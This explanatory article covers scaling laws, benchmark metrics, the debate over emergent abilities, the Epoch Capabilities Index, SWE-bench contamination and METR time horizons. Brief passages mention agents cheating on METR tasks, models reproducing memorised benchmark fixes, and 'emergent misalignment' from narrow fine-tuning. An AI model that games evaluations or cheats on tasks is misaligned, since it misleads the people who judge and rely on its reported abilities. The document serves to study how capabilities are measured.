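# Benchmark Gains of Conversational AI and the Debate over Emergent Abilities

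## How language models are scaled and scored, and what "emergent" means

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer people. Developers have made these models far larger since 2020, and scores on standard tests have climbed quickly. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, described tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did well, and called such abilities "emergent". A Stanford group argued a year later that the apparent jumps came from the scoring rules. Researchers still disagree about how suddenly new abilities arrive and whether they can be predicted. This matters in practice because developers cannot prepare for dangerous abilities they do not foresee.

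### Tokens, loss and pre-training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its collection of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

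Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pre-training, software runs the model over a large body of text, compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, which start out random) to make the right token slightly more likely. The model picks up facts and grammar through these adjustments, without anyone writing them in.

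Researchers measure a language model's success by its loss. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and report it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Many papers instead give the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. An average loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

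### From base model to conversational agent

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. One example is Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, an openly released research model with no instruction tuning or training on human feedback. Given a question, a base model may well produce another question instead of an answer. It can still perform useful tasks through few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the new problem and the model continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters. Most of the early evidence about emergent abilities came from models prompted this way.

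Developers turn a base model into a conversational agent through post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it further on many tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers make reasoning models mostly through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, until the model writes out long intermediate steps before answering. Many agents can also call tools such as a search engine. A finished agent's test score therefore reflects its pre-training, post-training, prompt and tools together, whereas the scaling laws below describe pre-training alone.

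### What a scaling law predicts

Scale is measured by the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues related these by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. For each token, training requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to compute the corrections. The Delphi model above has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the "3e20" in its name.

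A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a smooth function of these quantities. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data are plentiful

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their advice for a developer with ten times more compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and to increase the data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and came to a different conclusion: parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the formula that most later work uses,

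L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on finite data.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to the very small size of many of Kaplan's models and to the use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made training on less data look worse than it should have. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, add that small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 combinations they recovered an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The smooth curve therefore depends on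 well-tuned runs, and a ragged one may only reflect poor tuning.

Hoffmann's published constants also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and showed that the constants fit them poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

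DeepMind, for example, trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00 nats, for Gopher and 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats, for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower, despite its smaller size, because Gopher was trained on too little data.

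Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model has had, which matters for any claim about "small" and "large" models.

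The Delphi team registered a forecast in advance for its largest run (10²³ FLOP, 25 billion parameters), using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. This accurate extrapolation depended on a careful recipe. In a re-analysis of the same suite, *Meta Models* (2026), the plain Hoffmann formula was fitted to 81 small runs and missed seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. The formula's error is about five times the 0.03-nat gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

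Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula cannot convert a 0.03-nat difference in loss into a difference in exam scores. Loss is averaged over every token in the text, and most of those tokens have no bearing on law or chemistry questions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain that the probability of a correct answer is exp(−loss on that answer), but the loss on that answer is not the pre-training loss.

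*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then broke upward. Du and colleagues did observe in their own models that, if the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to get equal scores, whatever their size. This pattern helps in comparing existing models, but it can't be used to predict the score at a loss that no model has yet reached.

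### Four ways to score an answer

A metric turns a model's output into a number, and much of the argument about emergence depends on four metrics. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines all four, two of which apply to answers that the model writes out.

Suppose two models are asked to add 2718 and 3142, and each digit counts as one token. The correct answer is 5860, but the weaker model writes 9312 and the stronger one writes 5850. *Exact match* gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so both models get 0. *Token edit distance* is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. It is 4 for the weaker model and 1 for the stronger one.

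The other two metrics apply to multiple-choice questions, which the model can answer without writing anything. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, describes how testers compute the log-probability of each option and take the option with the highest as the model's answer. Suppose B is correct, and the weaker model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, while the stronger gives 0.36, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08. *Multiple-choice grade* is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. For the weaker model, that is 0.40² + 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.70.

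| Metric | Weaker model | Stronger model | Perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 |

Edit distance shows an improvement on the sum that exact match does not. The grade on the question goes from no credit to full credit, although the probability of the right option has risen only from 0.30 to 0.38.

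Graded metrics have weaknesses too. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlates only weakly with exact match, which is probably what the user cares about. Du and colleagues warn that a falling Brier score does not always mean progress on the task. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by always putting a probability of 0.70 on option A and 0.10 on each of the others. If the correct answers are evenly spread, its Brier score averages 1.02. If it switches to blind guessing, with 0.25 on each option, its score falls to 0.75, an improvement of about a quarter, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

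Comparing Brier scores between papers can also mislead, because papers may define the score differently. For questions with two outcomes, Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as a single squared error, which is half the sum of the squared errors for both options. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer scores 0.09 by the first definition and 0.18 by the second.

### The senses of "emergent"

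*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to the philosopher G. H. Lewes in 1877, and the idea's popularity to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that one cannot understand large aggregates of particles by extrapolating from the properties of a few, and that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". In this sense, life is an emergent property of chemistry. The claim is about levels of description and does not imply that anything happens quickly. Some complexity scientists, including David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, want to hold language models to this older standard by asking for evidence of a new and simpler organisation inside the network.

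In a second sense, "emergent" means "learned without explicit programming". CSET, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because engineers design only the network's structure and the training procedure. Saying that a model has emergent abilities is therefore true but conveys almost no information, since even a tiny model's ability to use plural endings qualifies. Berti and colleagues note a related loose usage in the media, where the word means anything a model can do from examples in its prompt.

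The debate centres on the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Read literally, this includes abilities that improve gradually. CSET compares professional basketball players with their five-year-old selves, who lacked the skill that the adults developed through years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues plainly meant something more striking, which Schaeffer and colleagues separated into two properties. *Sharpness* is a change from failure to success over a narrow range of scale. *Unpredictability* means that the scale at which this change occurs could not be predicted from smaller models.

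("Emergent misalignment" is a different usage again: it refers to broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from further training on a narrow task, and not to anything that appears with scale.)

A change can be sharp and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Writers often treat sharpness and unpredictability as one thing, and Wei and colleagues encourage this when they infer from an ability's absence in small models that nobody could have extrapolated it. That inference holds only if the test score is all we can learn from a small model. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy on hard tests stays near chance, but the probabilities they give to correct answers improve steadily. The Marin Community team forecasts those probabilities first and then converts them into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, so it expects accuracy to stay flat and then rise. The team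 fits this curve to a pool of other models, some of which must already have risen above chance, so the method would not work for a task on which every existing model fails.

An ability can also surprise people without any sudden jump, if it improves steadily but faster than they expect. In 2021, researchers entered a forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and, according to CSET, dramatically underestimated how well language models would score on certain tasks by 2022. Their forecasts a year later, for 2023, were much better. Scores also don't always improve steadily. In their 2025 work on the 46 tasks, Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that had both tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. In one project, the scores followed a clean scaling law. In the other, which gave the models fewer answer choices and differed in other details,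 the scores went both up and down as the loss fell.

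## Scores on fixed tests and combined indices

The most visible evidence of progress in conversational agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish scores when they release an agent, so the usual chart plots scores against release dates. A steep rise on such a chart shows that products improved quickly. It cannot by itself show that an ability appeared at a certain scale, because an agent's score reflects its post-training and tools as well as its size.

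### Scores since GPT-4

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, developers have moved on to harder tests as their models' scores on older ones neared the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.0%, according to developers' figures collected by the software vendor CodingFleet. Scores are lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, measured 53% for Fable 5 in June 2026, more than seven points above the next model.

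Mathematics scores have risen fastest. FrontierMath is a set of research-style problems in four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Fable 5 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% and called the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate better models from worse ones.

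Some of this rise may come from changes in the test and how people run it. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are for a second version of Tier 4, which the research organisation Epoch AI ran with its own software and maximum reasoning effort. CodingFleet lists only 39.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger variant of GPT-5.5. The software around a model can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface.

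For coding, the standard test from 2024 until early 2026 was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each of its 500 problems starts from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the human repair, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. Some tests failed before the repair and should now pass, while others check that the change has broken nothing else. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass. By CodingFleet's count, the scores of successive Claude models rose from 33.4% to 93.9%.

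### Why a single test saturates

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A test is also uninformative at the other end of its range, because models of very different ability all score near zero on it. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams, gives a simple account of both effects. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

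P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates more able models from less able ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose a = 1 and four successive models have abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3 relative to the difficulty. Their expected scores are about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Ability rises by two units each time, but the score rises by 22 points, then 46, then 22. Someone who saw only this test would report a breakthrough between the second and third models and a slowdown after it, even though ability rose steadily. This bears on claims about emergence, because steady growth in ability produces a score curve on a single test that stays near the floor and then rises sharply.

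A combined index avoids this problem by using tests of different difficulty. An early model may have taken an easy test and a medium one, and a recent model the medium one and a hard one. Their results on the medium test show how the two models compare and how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method for AI, estimates the abilities of all models and the difficulties of all tests together on one numerical scale.

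Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index applies the item response curve to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of a single question. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change its result. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 can be interpreted only by its distance from other scores.

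According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version of the index uses only benchmark scores, with no information about release date, developer or compute. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about its capability. The fitting procedure is Bayesian. It starts from broad assumptions, updates them using the scores, and produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of that range along with a 90% interval. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main reason for adopting this procedure.

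Epoch illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

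A ten-point gain in ability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress looks much more abrupt on a plot of ARC-AGI scores.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch fits separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, using only those that set a new record on release. Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, finds a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for the rest. Some of the record-setting models behind the two lines are:

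| Model | Release | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Other | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Other | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Other | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 | fixed |
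| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Reasoning | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

At 14 index points a year, the leading model would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months and on WeirdML in about two and a half years. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the same gain on ARC-AGI would have taken more than two years. Epoch AI notes in its guide to the scores that, when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete.

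In September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the new trend line began about 4.7 points above the old one, a gap equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old trend had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144 instead of 162.

The older models did not improve as steadily as the straight line fitted to their scores implies. The best score barely changed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nearly a year apart, and then rose 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's interval is wide enough that the flat first year may partly reflect measurement error. But if the figures are roughly right, models that Epoch does not count as reasoning models were already improving by more than 6 points a year before the switch to reasoning models was complete. Epoch AI had also estimated earlier that progress on the index sped up by 90% from April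 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in the METR time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024. Reasoning models probably account for much of the acceleration, but the timing allows for other causes.

The line for reasoning models has held up so far. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it predicts a record of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts its score at 166, close to the forecast. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, which can move a model's score by a point or so.

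Steady growth in general capability may explain only part of the jump in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from 10% to 88%. The ECI rose 12.5 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. For that rise alone to produce the jump, the test would need a slope of about 0.34, well above ARC-AGI's 0.21. Either Tier 4 is an unusually steep test, Anthropic's models improved more in mathematics than in general, or the change of version contributed to the gain.

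Models can improve unevenly across domains. Epoch also calculates versions of the index for single domains, scaled so that a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1, with a lower general score of 164, scored 167 in software engineering. A single general score hides such differences, and averaging could also hide a sudden gain on a narrow type of task.

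The steadiness of the index also depends partly on the choice of scale. Item response theory assumes that scores follow an S-curve in ability, and the fitting procedure adjusts the ability scale to match. With a different curve, the same scores would give a different scale, on which the straight trend might bend. The procedure uses no dates, so it doesn't force the trend over time to be straight, and the finding is real. But the finding concerns ability as the index defines it, and doesn't prove that changes inside the models are gradual.

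### Testing for an acceleration

Two straight lines drawn after the fact are weak evidence that progress sped up, since almost any wobbly series will look better with a break in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes a stricter approach by asking which curves would have predicted later results from earlier ones. The study, published in April, uses four measures of ability:

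- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of the METR time horizon;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of a US olympiad qualifying exam;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the second version of the machine-learning test.

Epoch built the last two with the item response model. For WeirdML V2, it first corrected the scores for guessing and for problems on which even a perfect model could not reach 100%. The corrected score is (raw score − guessing score) / (best possible score − guessing score), with negative results set to zero. If guessing gives 25% and the best possible score is 100%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

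Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is ability and t is time in years:

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A possible jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | A possible change of rate at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very mild acceleration |
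| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it. Using expanding-window cross-validation, it fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, measured the curve's error on later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves by their error over the following six months. It also prepared each data set in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions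 each time.

Each series has so few models that a single release can decide which curve ranks first. Epoch therefore checked whether the ranking changed when it left out observations one at a time, or in blocks of a tenth of the data where it used daily values. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

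The study found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split performed best across the three, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as among other models. On any one measure, though, several of the accelerating curves also did well. The data therefore favour an acceleration but do not establish its shape, and the possible shapes lead to very different forecasts. Two straight lines imply steady progress at the new rate, while the hyperbolic curve implies a singularity.

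WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the test's setting, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. This exception is therefore weaker evidence than the three positive results, but it suggests that the speed-up isn't uniform.

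The jump with reasoning models is the closest thing in this evidence to a sudden general advance, but it differs from emergence as Wei and colleagues define it because developers changed how they trained and ran the models. Epoch notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written intermediate steps all arrived within a few months, so their effects cannot be separated using the trend. The trend also does not show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. It does show that a forecast based only on the older models would have been too low.

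Epoch's three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes tasks in these areas convenient both for benchmarks and for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Developers have explicitly targeted these areas. A trend built from such tests will therefore tend to overstate progress on tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as judging whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not help, because they would share the same bias. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures.

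### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A model can also score well on a test because it saw the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to this because its problems and solutions come from public code that many developers use to train models. OpenAI created the test in 2024 by having engineers screen an older set of problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

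OpenAI first saw signs of trouble when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a parameter of that name may have been added to the software around version 4.1, and it implemented the parameter.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the correct solution and up to 15 turns to elicit details from each model. A judge model rated the responses, and for the strong cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Gemini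 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

The tests were often faulty too. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the problem description. These percentages overstate the fault rate of the whole set because they apply only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500.

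Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. When OpenAI wrote its verdict, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown but may mostly reflect this ceiling. CodingFleet lists a score of 93.9% for a later Claude model, which implies that the model passed at least 50 of the 82. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

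OpenAI had a commercial motive to retire SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had repeatedly held the record on it, according to CodingFleet. But Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark separately and also rates it as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight other benchmarks Epoch looked at, it could verify one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

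Combining many tests limits how much any one of them can distort an index, but it helps less if developers tune their models to all the popular benchmarks at once. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. Contamination cannot explain the whole rise in scores, though, because models have reportedly helped solve problems that had no published answers to memorise. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

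### From a score to an ability

Even a clean, correctly marked test may not measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists say a measurement has construct validity if it accurately reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people who rely on a model care whether it can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular set of mathematics questions. The two can differ, and Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered the scores.

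One remedy is to infer a hidden ability from many tests, as psychologists do with people and as Epoch does with the ECI. Kearns argues that this method has a problem with language models that it does not have with people, because models differ enormously in size and size affects nearly every score. The main "ability" it finds may therefore be little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. In his alternative, size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, this approach fitted the data more parsimoniously than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws.

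The ECI makes no such correction, and adding one for the leading agents would be hard because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Artificial Analysis has even reasoned from scores to size, suggesting that Claude Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's previous public models because it answered so many factual questions correctly. The lack of a correction matters for the debate about emergence, where size is supposed to explain ability and the two must therefore be measured separately. It may not matter much for comparing products, since a large model that scores well is still useful.

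The choice of tests also shapes any combined score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted alternative to the ECI, included tests of professional work, coding in a terminal and customer service with tools in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first among 74 in November, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The researchers chose fields where they expected advanced models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate.

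Scores on the Intelligence Index are not comparable across its versions either. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* found that many comparisons used an outdated version of the index, on which Fable 5.1 led 66 to 61. On the version current in September, both models scored 53. A high score can also be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average, and generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. A person who uses the model on a cheaper setting may not get the same performance.

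Most benchmarks also give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis designed its AA-Omniscience test to measure factual knowledge and hallucination together. Claude Fable 5 led the test in June with a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

Guessing matters to users even when accuracy is equal. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrong 20 times and the second only twice, and both answer "I don't know" to the rest. Ordinary accuracy scores, and indices built from them, would rank the two models equally, but a user would have to check every answer from the first.

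Epoch has tried to find out how well scores on its own index, the ECI, reflect performance on ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November the successors to both models topped the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that they still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

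## Long tasks and comparisons with people

Comparisons with people give managers a more useful unit than the ECI, since a score of 166 doesn't show what work a model can take over. The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert, and calls this length the model's time horizon.

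### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people checking the task for faults.

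The agent then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in item response theory. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 80%. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

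This formula is close to the model behind the ECI, but it uses human working time to fix each task's difficulty in advance, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. Ability is log₂ h, so it rises in a straight line over time if the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knew the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could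 each solve one.

### From seven months to four

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the longest time horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. If the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, or 3.8 years at that rate.

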